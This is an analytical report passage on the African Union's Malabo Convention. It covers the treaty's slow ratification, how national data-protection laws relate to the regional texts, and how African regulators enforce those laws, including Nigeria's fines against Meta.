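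| Malabo Convention | June 2014 | June 2023 | Almost 9 years |
| Road Safety Charter | January 2016 | About March 2026 | About 10 years |

The table overstates how quickly AU treaties take effect because it includes only those that entered into force. The African Union's *Progress Report of the Ministerial Committee on the Challenges of Ratification* (2025) found that 25 of 65 treaties had not entered into force. One recent example is a protocol on the right to a nationality, which needs 15 ratifications. The AU adopted it in February 2024, and no state had ratified it by September 2026, when Senegal's government approved a draft law to do so, according to GLOBALCIT's *Senegal takes first step towards ratifying the African Protocol* (2026).

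The free-trade agreement entered into force by far the fastest, although it needed 22 ratifications and the Malabo Convention only 15. The agreement's members promise to cut tariffs for one another, so a government that stays out misses those cuts. A state gains much less from joining the Malabo Convention, because it can pass a privacy law without joining. But trade benefits can't be the whole explanation, because the Decentralisation Charter, on the powers of local government, doesn't offer them either. The same summit adopted it on the same day as the Malabo Convention, and it entered into force in half the time.

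### Why ratification takes so long

Parliamentary procedure is the most obvious possible cause of slow ratification. UNDP counts five steps from negotiation to deposit in Senegal and Cameroon, and nine in Tanzania. In Burkina Faso, the foreign ministry sends the treaty to the National Assembly, where a committee reports on it. The full assembly then debates it and passes a law authorising ratification, which the president signs. Before signing, the president can ask the Constitutional Council to review the law. If the council finds a conflict with the constitution, ratification has to wait until the constitution is amended.

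Yet the number of steps does not predict much about how quickly a state ratifies. Senegal was the first state to join the Malabo Convention, while Cameroon, with the same number of steps, signed in 2021 and had not ratified three years later. Kenya's record is more revealing because it ratified two treaties at very different speeds, both under the same 2012 law on treaty-making. According to AfricanLII, an online library of African law, Kenya signed the free-trade agreement on 21 March 2018 and deposited its ratification 50 days later. It signed the Democracy Charter in June 2008 and did not deposit its ratification until February 2022. So procedure might explain a delay of several months, but delays of many years mostly reflect how much a government wants the treaty.

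Kenya has also taken these steps for the Niamey Convention on cross-border cooperation, which was adopted on the same day as the Malabo Convention. The National Assembly approved the Niamey Convention in March 2024 (Mzalendo, *This House adopts the Report of the Departmental Committee on Defence*, 2024), and Kenya deposited its ratification in late May. If the Assembly approved the Malabo Convention, Kenya could probably become a party within a few months.

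The Gambia had similar priorities. It signed the Malabo Convention in December 2022 but had not ratified it by October 2025. In 2026, its National Assembly approved the AU's convention on violence against women, which the AU had adopted only the year before (Krubally, 2026), and then the Niamey Convention (The Point, *Niamey Convention ratified*, 2026). The gender minister proposed the first motion, and the minister for lands and regional government proposed the second. The Malabo Convention may have no obvious minister to champion it because it covers commerce, privacy and crime. This is a guess, but it fits Chatham House's complaint about combining three subjects in one treaty.

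The AU's ministerial committee also blames limited involvement of interested groups, missing translations, outdated treaties and a lack of technical capacity. This matches Friel's argument that governments feel little ownership of texts that AU officials and think-tanks drafted.

The evidence that cost delays ratification is weaker. The regulator that the convention requires is expensive for a small state, but a government can ratify the convention and then neglect the regulator. Funding is a problem even in Kenya, which already has a regulator. Naliaka describes a policy brief, commissioned by the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya, that proposes letting the regulator keep part of the fines and registration fees it collects so that it depends less on the treasury.

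Objections to the convention's text began before its adoption. Diplo's teaching slides, *The Malabo Convention* (2024), include a 2013 online petition against the draft. In *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance* (2025), Otieno warns that governments could use the convention's broad cybercrime provisions to restrict free expression or expand surveillance. Youth Democracy Cohort, which supports ratification, lists other criticisms, including that the convention does not define a personal data breach or require transparency about algorithms.

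Some governments think their own laws are better than the convention. According to the Kenyan brief, a widespread belief that Kenya's laws are more modern has delayed accession. Otieno writes that South Africa has preferred to develop its own framework, while Nigeria has aligned many of its practices with the convention without ratifying it. Joining would bring such states few new rules at home, but the Kenyan brief argues that national laws cannot provide enforcement across borders.

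Governments can also choose other cybercrime treaties. Chatham House counts 13 African states that have ratified the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty. Morocco joined it in 2018 but had not signed the Malabo Convention by July 2024. Kenya is pursuing both the Malabo Convention and a cybercrime treaty with 82 parties, evidently the Budapest Convention. According to Dawan Africa's *Kenya moves closer to joining global cybercrime treaty after public review*, joining the larger treaty would give Kenya access to legal assistance and electronic evidence from all its parties. An investigator in Nairobi tracing a fraudster through servers in Europe would find that much more useful than cooperation with 16 African states.

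The United Nations cybercrime convention opened for signature on 25 October 2025, and by the end of that month 21 African states had signed it, as many as had signed the Malabo Convention in a decade. During the negotiations, several African governments cited the Malabo Convention's inadequacy as a reason to support the UN treaty. But competition from other treaties can't explain the Malabo Convention's whole delay. The UN treaty did not exist for most of that time, and Senegal belongs to both the Budapest and Malabo conventions. Neither the UN treaty nor the Budapest Convention is a substitute for the Malabo Convention's chapter on data protection.

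### Attempts to speed up ratification

AU bodies have been asking governments to ratify treaties for more than twenty years. The Executive Council appealed to all members in 2003, in the African Union's *Decision on the Status of Signature and Ratification of AU Treaties*. In 2009 it told them to start ratifying each new treaty within a year of its adoption, and repeated the instruction in 2016 in the African Union's *Decision on the Challenges of Ratification/Accession*. Under that rule, every government should have begun ratifying the Malabo Convention by June 2015. The first ratification came more than a year later, and many governments had not signed by 2024. The 2016 decision also asked states to set up national committees that would report on their progress to the AU's ministerial committee.

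AU officials have also appealed for ratification of the Malabo Convention. In October 2018, at a cybercrime forum in Addis Ababa, Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, called for states to ratify it immediately (ENA, *AU Urges Member States to Ratify Malabo Convention*, 2018). Guinea deposited its accession on the day the forum opened, but it had completed the domestic steps in July. The next two years had the most deposits, with three each. The appeal may have helped a little, though the numbers are too small to tell. There is no sign yet of a comparable increase after the African human-rights commission's appeal in Banjul in October 2025.

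The UNDP project offered practical help as well as encouragement, and focused on six countries: Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mozambique, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal and Tunisia. Sweden provided about $5.1 million of the $6.1 million available for the revised project, which needed $8.9 million. In 2021, UNDP cut the number of treaties it promoted from six to three. The remaining three covered human rights, democracy and corruption, and did not include the Malabo Convention.

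Kenya ratified the Democracy Charter in January 2021 and deposited the document a year later. Both steps came after the project began and followed more than a decade of inaction. The project may have contributed, but a single case can't show how much. The AU and UNDP discussed priorities for a second phase at a meeting in Dakar in October 2023, according to UNDP's *3rd Coordination Meeting Explores Accelerating the Ratification, Domestication and Implementation* (2023).

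### The planned revision

In June 2022, when the Malabo Convention was still two ratifications short of entering into force, the AU was looking for a consultant to recommend changes to it. Diplo's timeline has a one-word entry for 2023, "Revisionists". Little information about the plan has become public since then, and the AU does not appear to have published a draft amendment or a timetable.

The case for revision is fairly strong. The convention predates current AI systems, and both the Kenyan brief and the Youth Democracy Cohort call for it to cover them. But announcing a revision gives governments a reason to wait, since few parliaments want to spend time on a text that may soon change. The brief argues that revision is instead a reason to join, because joining would give Kenya a say in the amendments. That argument will probably appeal most to governments that already want to shape the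 rules.

Revision could also repeat the original delay. If amendments need fifteen ratifications, and states deposit them at the rate they did between 2016 and 2023, the new text would enter into force almost seven years after the first deposit. Until then, regulators would work with the 2014 text. The AU could issue guidance on AI much sooner, but the guidance would not be binding.

### What ratification counts can show

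Ratification records are good evidence of which states have accepted a legal duty and when. They also give some indication of a government's priorities, especially when it joins some treaties within weeks and leaves others for a decade. They are much weaker evidence of what governments do, since many passed relevant laws without joining a treaty and others could join and then do nothing.

allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) argues that African institutions should measure cooperation by what they accomplish together, not by how many agreements they endorse. In INTERPOL's Operation Serengeti 2.0, for example, police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom arrested 1,209 people and recovered $97.4 million between June and August 2025. The Malabo Convention had 16 parties, so at least two of those African countries took part without belonging to it.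 Treaties still have a role, according to the article, because investigators need lawful powers and evidence that courts will accept.

To tell where a national law came from, a researcher has to compare its contents with the convention and with the other models its drafters could have copied. A list of ratifications is not enough, even alongside the dates of national laws.

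## National data-protection laws compared with the regional texts

Most African countries now have a general data-protection law, one that covers personal data across the economy and not just in a single sector such as banking. Cape Verde passed the continent's first in 2001. By April 2026 there were 44, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Data Protection Africa's *Mapping the progress (and delays) for data protection in Africa* (2024) found that the total had more than doubled in the decade to January 2024. The Malabo Convention, which obliges its parties to pass such a law, dates from near the start of that decade, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the increase.

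### Counting the laws

CIPIT's dashboard covers 54 of the AU's 55 members. It counts 44 with a data-protection law and 7 without one, which leaves three unaccounted for. Techeconomy's *Paradigm Initiative Calls Out African Countries Yet to Enact Data Protection Laws* (2026) lists the eleven places that Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital-rights group, said still had no law in January 2026: the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya, Mozambique, Namibia, Sierra Leone, South Sudan, Sudan and Western Sahara. Taking eleven from 55 leaves 44, so CIPIT's count of countries with a law was right and its count of countries without one was too low. CIPIT may have put some states with a bill in progress in a separate category.

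Other counts are slightly higher. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) gives about 45 after Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law in January, and WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) repeats a figure of 45 from the payments company Yellow Card. The extra country is probably the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has no separate privacy act but regulates personal data through its Digital Code. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports that Congolese officials recently clarified which uses of data need prior authorisation. Liberia's president then signed a data-protection act in August, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), which brings the total to 45 or 46.

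Older counts also depend on the definition of a law. Two legal scholars cited below counted Malawi among the countries with a law in 2022, but Data Protection Africa still classed Malawi's law as a draft in January 2024. Seychelles passed an act in 2002 but never implemented it, and replaced it in 2023.

### Parties and non-parties

The table below includes laws as of July 2024, to match the AU's latest list of parties. The Democratic Republic of Congo counts as having no general law.

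| | General law | No general law | Total | Share with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the Malabo Convention | 14 | 2 | 16 | 88% |
| Not a party | 24 | 15 | 39 | 62% |
| All AU members | 38 | 17 | 55 | 69% |

The two parties without a law are Mozambique and Namibia. The 24 non-parties with one include Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. (The Central African Republic passed its law at some point in 2024. If it did so before July, the non-parties' share rises to 64 percent.)

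Parties were therefore 26 percentage points more likely to have a law. If membership and legislation were unrelated, a gap at least this large in the parties' favour would occur by chance about one time in nineteen. The two are probably related, but the table doesn't show which came first.

| When the state passed its first general law | Parties |
|---|---|
| Before the AU adopted the convention in June 2014 | Angola, Cape Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Senegal |
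| After June 2014, but before it ratified | Congo, Guinea, Mauritania, Niger, São Tomé and Príncipe, Togo |
| After it ratified | Rwanda, Zambia |
| Not yet | Mozambique, Namibia |

Twelve of the fourteen parties with a general data-protection law passed it before they ratified the convention. The other two, Rwanda and Zambia, ratified before passing theirs, but Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in African data protection laws* dates both acts to 2021, before the convention entered into force in June 2023. No party has therefore passed its first general law since the convention began to bind it.

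A fairer test starts with the 26 states that had no general law at the end of 2019. Rwanda, Mozambique, Namibia and, a year later, Zambia joined the convention without having legislated, and two of the four (50 percent) have since passed a law. None of the other 22 was a party in July 2024, and 14 of them (64 percent) had passed a law by November 2026, from Egypt in 2020 to Liberia in 2026. Four states are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the other 22 did at least as well even though they include countries at war, such as Sudan.

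So the parties' lead in the first table is mostly a selection effect, because states that already had a law found it easy to join the convention. Gabon, which has had a law since 2011, may soon be another example, as its government announced plans to ratify in early 2026.

This does not rule out an earlier influence. The six states in the middle row passed their laws after the AU had published a finished text, and four of them (Congo, Mauritania, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Togo) had already signed it. That would fit the finding by Hoffman's team that treaties have most of their effect around the time of signature.

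### What the laws have in common

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian specialist in privacy law, and Bertil Cottier of the University of Lugano have compared the texts in the most detail. Cottier and Greenleaf (2022), *Data Protection*, a presentation in Accra, checked the regional instruments and the 35 national laws they then counted for 38 standard features, which they sorted by age. The oldest features, including a person's right to see and correct their data, date from the Council of Europe's 1981 data-protection treaty, known as Convention 108. A later group comes from the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which added independent regulators and limits on automated decisions. The newest, such as a duty to report data breaches and fines based on a company's turnover, come from a revised Convention 108 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016.

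The older features are nearly universal in African data-protection laws. All 35 laws gave people a right to correct their data, 34 gave them a right of access, and 33 required reasonable security. The Malabo Convention, the ECOWAS act and the SADC model law also broadly match the European standards of 1981 and 1995. The newest features appear mostly in recent laws, such as those of Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda and Egypt, and in updated older ones, such as Benin's. African laws written after 2016 were therefore likely to include features that the 2014 Malabo Convention lacks.

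Cottier and Greenleaf found no distinctively African standards in the regional texts and only a few in national laws, such as rules on the privacy of dead people. Many laws also still required companies to notify the regulator or get its permission before processing data, a system Europe had largely given up. Cottier and Greenleaf warn that they compared only the wording of the laws. Two countries can have the same article and apply it very differently, or not at all.

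They also trace the convention's contents back through earlier laws. France passed a data-protection law in 1978, and the EU directive followed in 1995. Senegal drew on both for its act of 2008. The ECOWAS act of 2010 drew on Senegal's, and the Malabo Convention drew on the ECOWAS act. King'ori's comparison of the regional texts supports the last step, because she finds that the convention's principles are closest in wording to those of ECOWAS. If this is right, the convention took its contents from laws like those in several countries and was not the source of those laws.

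One clause shows the copying. Article 28 of Senegal's act allows officials and companies to link separate data files only if this causes no discrimination and takes away none of people's rights and guarantees. Cottier and Greenleaf found the same French sentence in the laws of Algeria, Benin, Burkina Faso, Congo, Gabon, Guinea and Mauritania. Only four of these eight countries had joined the Malabo Convention by 2024, and only four belonged to ECOWAS at the time of the comparison, but all eight use French in government. The convention has a similar rule, so the countries that legislated after 2014 could have taken theirs from it. Gabon could not have, because its law is three years older than the convention.

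Breach notification is a better test of the convention's influence, because the convention does not require it. By 2022, 17 of the 35 African laws obliged companies to report data breaches. Cottier and Greenleaf trace this rule to a 2003 California statute and say it reached Africa through European drafts. The SADC model law is the only regional text in their account of it. Rwanda and Zambia both have the rule. According to King'ori, Zambia also took its definition of biometric data from the GDPR, because the convention doesn't define the term. So even Rwanda and Zambia, which ratified the convention before legislating and are the states whose laws it most likely shaped, also drew on other models.

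The convention's most original feature is that it covers three subjects in one text. Patricia Boshe, in her introduction to *African Data Protection Laws* (Atuguba, Hennemann and colleagues, 2024), sees this as the AU's own invention and as evidence of a distinct African approach, although she accepts that many national laws were transplants from abroad. Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo also combine subjects, regulating personal data within broad digital codes, but neither had joined the convention by July 2024. Their drafters may have borrowed its structure without accepting its obligations, or may have found it convenient to send parliament one bill.

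### Binding and voluntary regional texts

The regional economic communities offer a rough natural experiment, because they wrote data-protection texts of differing legal force at about the same time. The Economic Community of Central African States (ECCAS) adopted a model law in 2013 that closely follows that of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). The Arab Maghreb Union, in North Africa, wrote no data-protection text. Some countries belong to more than one community, so they are counted in more than one row below.

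| Community | Data-protection text | Legal force | Members with a general law, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | Supplementary Act, 2010 | Binding | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| SADC | Model law, 2012 | Voluntary | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| ECCAS | Model law, 2013 | Voluntary | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| East African Community | Framework for cyber laws, 2010 | Recommendations | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Arab Maghreb Union | None | None | 4 of 5 (80%) |

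The binding ECOWAS text did not lead to noticeably wider coverage than a voluntary one, and the Maghreb did about as well with no regional text. The groups are small, and their members differ in wealth, stability and ties to Europe, so the table can't rule out that legal force has some effect. But if it mattered a great deal, ECOWAS should have noticeably wider coverage than the other groups.

Greenleaf and Cottier (2020), in *Comparing African Data Privacy Laws*, thought the regional agreements had more practical effect than the Malabo Convention. They considered ECOWAS the most mature case because eleven of its fifteen members had legislated in line with its act. However, four of those eleven (Cape Verde, Burkina Faso, Senegal and Benin) had already passed laws before 2010. Of the eleven members that still needed a law, seven passed one once the act was in place.

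The four ECOWAS members that had no data-protection law in 2022 were The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Sierra Leone. They had gone twelve years without complying with the ECOWAS act, apparently without penalty. The Gambia's parliament passed a bill in September 2025, and Liberia followed in August 2026. Sierra Leone's bill was still before parliament in late November 2026. *Sierra Leone Data Protection Bill Risks Weakening Access to Information Rights* (Kamuskay, 2026) reports that civil-society groups want parliament to amend the bill, because it would also replace a strong 2013 law on access to information and might remove rights that people can currently enforce. If they are right, Sierra Leone could comply with the ECOWAS act and still leave its citizens with weaker rights to see state records than they have now.

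None of those four countries has French as its official language. All eight French-speaking members of ECOWAS had a law by 2022, compared with three of the seven others. The same act bound all fifteen, so language was a better predictor of whether a country had a law than legal duty was. Data Protection Africa's figures show a similar pattern. In January 2024, 75 percent of Francophone African countries had a law, and many had been among the first to pass one.

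In southern Africa, the model law gave ministries a full draft that they could adapt. It restricts data transfers even to other SADC members if they haven't adopted the model, which gives a state a small reason to adopt it. The East African framework offered much less. It is explicitly not a model law, and it recommends that governments follow international best practice without defining it and cautions them about the cost of a regulator. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda already had draft bills when the East African Community began this work, while Burundi and Tanzania had none. Kenya and Uganda passed their laws in 2019, Rwanda in 2021, Tanzania in 2022 and Burundi in 2026. The three countries with draft bills passed their laws first, and the framework made no visible difference to the order.

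### Europe, donors and trade

The EU had a more direct way to influence African legislators. Since the 1995 directive, European law has restricted the export of personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission does not consider "adequate". A European bank can move customer records to a call centre abroad much more easily if the Commission considers that country's protection adequate. The GDPR also applies to companies outside Europe that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so some African exporters must follow European rules whatever their own parliaments decide. CEPA, a Washington think-tank that maps the spread of the GDPR, says countries adopt European-style rules partly to keep data flowing and partly because they share Europe's concerns.

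Mauritius is the clearest case. It wanted to attract outsourced office work, mainly from Europe, and in 2004 it passed a law that drew heavily on the EU directive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a privacy think-tank's survey of seven countries, describes how Mauritius then amended the law twice to improve its chances of an adequacy decision. It replaced the law in 2017 with the same aim, and it still wants an adequacy decision. Mauritius ratified the Malabo Convention in March 2018, a few months after the new act, when its law had already followed European standards for fourteen years.

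Some scholars expect this market pressure to make states comply without enforcement, but EU adequacy decisions have been slow to arrive. By 2020, no African country had received one, so Greenleaf and Cottier describe the EU's influence as indirect and "aspirational". Kenya's talks with the EU entered their final stages only in mid-2026. European companies can also export data under standard contracts, so an adequacy decision is useful but not essential. Market access may explain the data-protection laws of Mauritius and perhaps Kenya, but it is a less likely explanation for those of Chad or Equatorial Guinea, which sell Europe few services that depend on personal data.

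Donors paid for much of the drafting. In 2008 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, launched HIPSSA, an EU-funded project to align African telecoms and internet laws. The project produced the SADC and ECCAS model laws. The Council of Europe has helped countries, including The Gambia, with their own legislation. In 2017 the AU, the EU and the ITU began a joint programme whose work included measuring how closely African data laws matched one another.

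Shared advisers make the influence of the regional texts harder to assess. Suppose European-funded experts advise both SADC and a member state's justice ministry. SADC's model law and the national law will resemble each other even if nobody in the ministry read the model law. Without the regional text, the same experts would probably have worked from the EU directive, which they already knew.

Regulators in French-speaking countries also learn from each other directly. Many modelled their authorities on France's regulator, the CNIL, and meet in a French-speaking association that shares advice and has helped newer members such as Madagascar. An official in Niger who needs a data-protection bill can adapt Senegal's in a few days, while an official in Liberia, who works in English, would have to translate it first or look to Ghana.

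African trade rules have so far had the least influence on national data laws. Salami (2022), in *Implementing the AfCFTA Agreement*, argues that differing national data laws will obstruct the African Continental Free Trade Area, because a company trading across the continent would have to comply with each law separately. That is a good reason for governments to align their laws in future, but it cannot explain the existing laws, since most are older than the free-trade agreement, which entered into force in 2019. The agreement's protocol on digital trade, which calls for more harmonisation of data rules, dates only from February 2024.

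By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws (Greenleaf 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Parliaments in Asia and Latin America passed privacy laws without an African convention to prompt them. Some of Africa's increase would almost certainly have happened without one too, and probably most of it would have.

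### Templates without obligations

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the regional economic communities have had "historically minimal influence on national laws". King'ori, writing for the same organisation in 2024, credits them with more influence. She agrees that the communities failed to make their members adopt consistent laws, and thinks that several competing models added to the fragmentation. But she also believes that the model laws inspired national governments to start their own debates, and that many national laws share a common core as a result.

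These judgements differ partly because they use different meanings of influence. If influence means that states did what the text required, when it required it, the record is poor. Four ECOWAS members ignored a binding act for more than a decade, and two parties to the Malabo Convention still have no data-protection law. If it means that drafters used the texts, King'ori's view has some support, including South Africa's use of the SADC model. In DomainingAfrica's *Only 10 of the 55 member states have signed the African Convention*, an AU official named Yedaly says that 18 states had used the Malabo Convention as guidance for their own cyber legislation when only three states had ratified it, so at least 15 of the 18 must have drawn on a treaty they had not ratified.

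The figure of 18 should be treated with some caution. It comes from an official with an interest in the convention's success, covers cyber legislation in general, and comes without the states' names or any detail on how much of the convention they used. It would count a ministry that read the convention once as well as one that copied whole chapters. Even so, it fits the rest of the evidence better than the view that ratification made governments act. A regional text can save a small ministry a lot of work whether or not the state joins.

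A regional template is much less useful to a country that already has a law. Governments are now revising their own acts faster than the regional bodies are revising their texts. Angola, a party to the convention, published a draft in 2025 with a section on AI, including rules for automated credit scoring that go well beyond the convention's single clause on automated decisions. Ghana, also a party, has drafted a bill that would treat personal data as the property of the person it describes, an idea found in none of the regional texts. Meanwhile, ECOWAS, SADC and the AU plan to update texts that are more than ten years old. Only nine or ten African states still need a first data-protection law, so a new template would have to offer the other 45 or so something they cannot write for themselves, such as a common rule for sending data across their borders.

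## Data-protection regulators and the rules in practice

A data-protection law has little effect until someone applies it. In April 2026, CIPIT counted 44 laws but only 37 operating data-protection authorities, so at least seven countries had a law and no working regulator. Yellow Card counted 45 laws and 39 authorities, WeeTracker reported the same month. A year earlier, the company had counted 39 laws and 34 authorities, according to TechTrendsKE's *39 African Nations Enact Data Laws, 34 Form Regulators* (2025), so new regulators are appearing about as fast as new laws.

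The gap between passing a data-protection law and setting up an authority used to be wider. The academic study *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa* cites a comparison by Greenleaf and Cottier in which 15 of 32 countries with laws had not set up an authority. In 2021, Paradigm Initiative put the figure at ten of 32, according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*. Its count may be lower because it treated authorities that existed only on paper as established. Lesotho, for instance, is not among the ten, but Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* describes a 2011 law whose commission the government had still not appointed.

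The delay between passing a data-protection law and setting up a regulator varies widely. Kenya appointed its first data commissioner in November 2020, a year after passing its act. *Data Protection Authorities in Africa* (Babalola and Sesan, 2021), the survey behind Paradigm Initiative's figures, reports that Africa's first authority opened in Burkina Faso in 2007, six years after Cape Verde passed the continent's first law. Uganda passed its law in 2019 and was still listed as having no authority in 2021.

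Seychelles is the extreme case. Its data-protection act of 2002 went unused for 21 years, though counts of African data-protection laws could have included it. The act required "data users" and "computer bureaux" to register but gave them few other duties, while its 2023 replacement lets the country's Information Commission carry out audits and impose fines, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes. An earlier report from the same think-tank (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022) attributes such gaps to weak political will, competing priorities and lack of money. Lack of money seems an unlikely explanation for Seychelles, one of Africa's richest countries per person.

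### What the laws allow regulators to do

The most systematic evidence on regulators' powers comes from *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025). Three researchers read the 20 national laws that had a public English version in March 2024 and checked whether each contained specific powers and penalties.

The three coders agreed only modestly at first, scoring 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They then discussed their reasons, decided to count only explicit wording, and coded the laws again, this time scoring 0.77. The higher score shows that they settled on a workable definition, but not that three people working separately would have reached the same answers.

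| Power or rule | Found | Not found | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data-protection authority | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Law covers government as well as companies | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Organisations must register or notify | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fines | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Criminal penalties | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority can impose sanctions itself | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Victims can sue for compensation | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Law reaches organisations abroad | 11 | 3 | 6 |
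| Periodic compliance audits | 10 | 9 | 1 |

These laws are strict on paper. In Lesotho and Eswatini, a chief executive can go to prison for the company's offence, a kind of criminal penalty that European data-protection law does not contain. But the team found no criminal prosecution under any of the 20 laws.

The size of the fines matters more than whether they exist. Kenya's regulator can impose up to 5 million shillings (about $40,000) or 1 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The maximum is therefore 1 million shillings for a firm with a turnover of 100 million, and 5 million for any firm with a turnover of 500 million or more. The GDPR's limit is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of 100 billion shillings could be fined up to 4 billion, 800 times the Kenyan maximum.

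The study's two main limits are that it leaves out most French-, Portuguese- and Arabic-speaking countries, including Senegal and Morocco, and that it covers what the laws contain, which is a poor guide to what regulators do.

### Independence, money and openness

A regulator will find it hard to fine a minister who controls its budget. In late 2021, a project of the media-development organisation Internews brought together regulators from Africa and Latin America. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022), who wrote up the discussions, describe authorities with small budgets and "skeleton staff", many of them inside ministries they were supposed to supervise.

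Two years later, Andere and Kathure (2024) reached much the same conclusion in *Strengthening Data Protection in Africa*, a report for the campaign group Access Now. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they judged most African authorities "not substantially independent". Kenya's office, for example, sat within the information ministry.

Both groups campaign for stronger regulators, so they have reason to stress the weaknesses, but a count of legal provisions also shows weaknesses. Of 36 countries in Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?*, only 11 clearly protected the head of the authority from improper removal. Another 11 did not, and 14 had ambiguous laws. In 22 countries the authority could raise its own revenue or accept outside funds, though this permission does not guarantee any money.

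Babalola and Sesan found that in 2021 most authorities also published little about their investigations or decisions, unlike European regulators. Older African case counts are therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. Regulators in at least Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa now announce major cases.

### Nigeria's cases against Meta

The largest penalty in this field is the $220 million fine that Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) imposed in July 2024 on Meta, the American owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. The FCCPC, which is not Nigeria's data regulator, acted under the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 and a set of penalty regulations from 2020. Commentators still often describe the penalty as a data-protection fine, and *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026) uses it as an example of African data laws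 in action.

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) investigated Meta jointly with the Nigeria Data Protection Commission and found breaches of both the country's 2019 data-protection regulation and competition law. According to the FCCPC's statement, reprinted in First Daily's *Nigerian govt slams N330bn fine on Facebook, WhatsApp owners* (2024), Meta had shared Nigerians' data without authorisation, forced a privacy policy on them without a real choice, and treated them worse than users in countries with similar rules. But the FCCPC's power to demand $220 million came from consumer and competition law.

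Meta appealed to a specialist tribunal, which upheld the penalty in April 2025 and struck out only one of the commission's orders (FCCPC, 2025). The tribunal also told Meta to stop certain data sharing, submit a new privacy policy for approval and cooperate with an independent audit (Chambers, *Merger Control 2025*, 2025). Meta threatened to withdraw from Nigeria. The deadline for payment passed in June 2025, and two months later neither side would say whether Meta had paid (Techpoint Africa, *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*, 2025). In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was negotiating a settlement with the FCCPC. So Nigeria does not seem to have collected the money more than two years after the fine was announced.

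The NDPC's own case went worse. After a 17-month investigation, it ordered Meta in February 2025 to pay $32.8 million, to obtain specific consent for targeted advertising, and to stop sending Nigerians' data abroad without approval. Meta sued, and in October 2025 the NDPC gave up the fine and all its orders in a settlement, according to *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026). That article republishes a report by the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, which obtained certified copies of the settlement. PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* gives the mistaken impression that the company paid.

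In exchange, Meta agreed to pay the commission's lawyers and to use its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection in line with Nigerian law, which it already had to obey. An NDPC spokesman defended the deal as a way to correct breaches without driving businesses away. In June 2026, the commission launched a two-year programme of privacy education and training with Meta's support (allAfrica, *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026). The regulator now has a reason to stay on good terms with a company it is supposed to police, though the training may well be useful.

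Both cases show that a very large fine has little force if the company can sue, threaten to leave and then negotiate, because a government that fears losing WhatsApp is in a weak bargaining position.

### Enforcement elsewhere

Most penalties are far smaller. Raji and colleagues put the usual African fine at less than $1 million. The table combines cases they list with more recent ones from Yellow Card's 2026 report.

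| Target | Country and year | Outcome | Party to the Malabo Convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppo, phone maker | Kenya, 2022 | Fine of 5 million shillings | No |
| Africell, telecoms company | Angola, 2023 | Fine of $150,000 | Yes |
| Yango, ride-hailing app | Côte d'Ivoire, 2023 | Warning and order to deactivate the app | Yes |
| MultiChoice, pay-television company | Nigeria, 2025 | Fine of about $500,000 | No |
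| Director of a digital lender | Uganda, 2025 | Prison sentence | No |
| Motor Vehicle Accident Fund, public body | Eswatini, 2023 | Fine of 150,000 emalangeni (about $8,000) | No |
| Department of Justice | South Africa, 2023 | Infringement notice with a fine of 5 million rand | No |

Kenya's regulator fined Oppo the legal maximum, about $40,000, for ignoring its earlier orders. Later, in 2023, it told the company behind Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises, to stop collecting data. Andere and Kathure write that the company "flagrantly ignored" the order, then argued that the regulator had failed to answer its request to resume. They think the company would have behaved differently if it had expected serious consequences. The maximum fine is small for a multinational, which may explain why it didn't.

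Uganda's first conviction under its data-protection act, in 2025, involved a lender that used personal data without consent. Ugandan law provides for fines on conviction, and Raji and colleagues could not establish that the regulator may impose penalties itself. The prison sentence may therefore reflect how parliament wrote the act as much as how tough the regulator is. In the same month, the regulator ordered Google to register with it (PPC Land).

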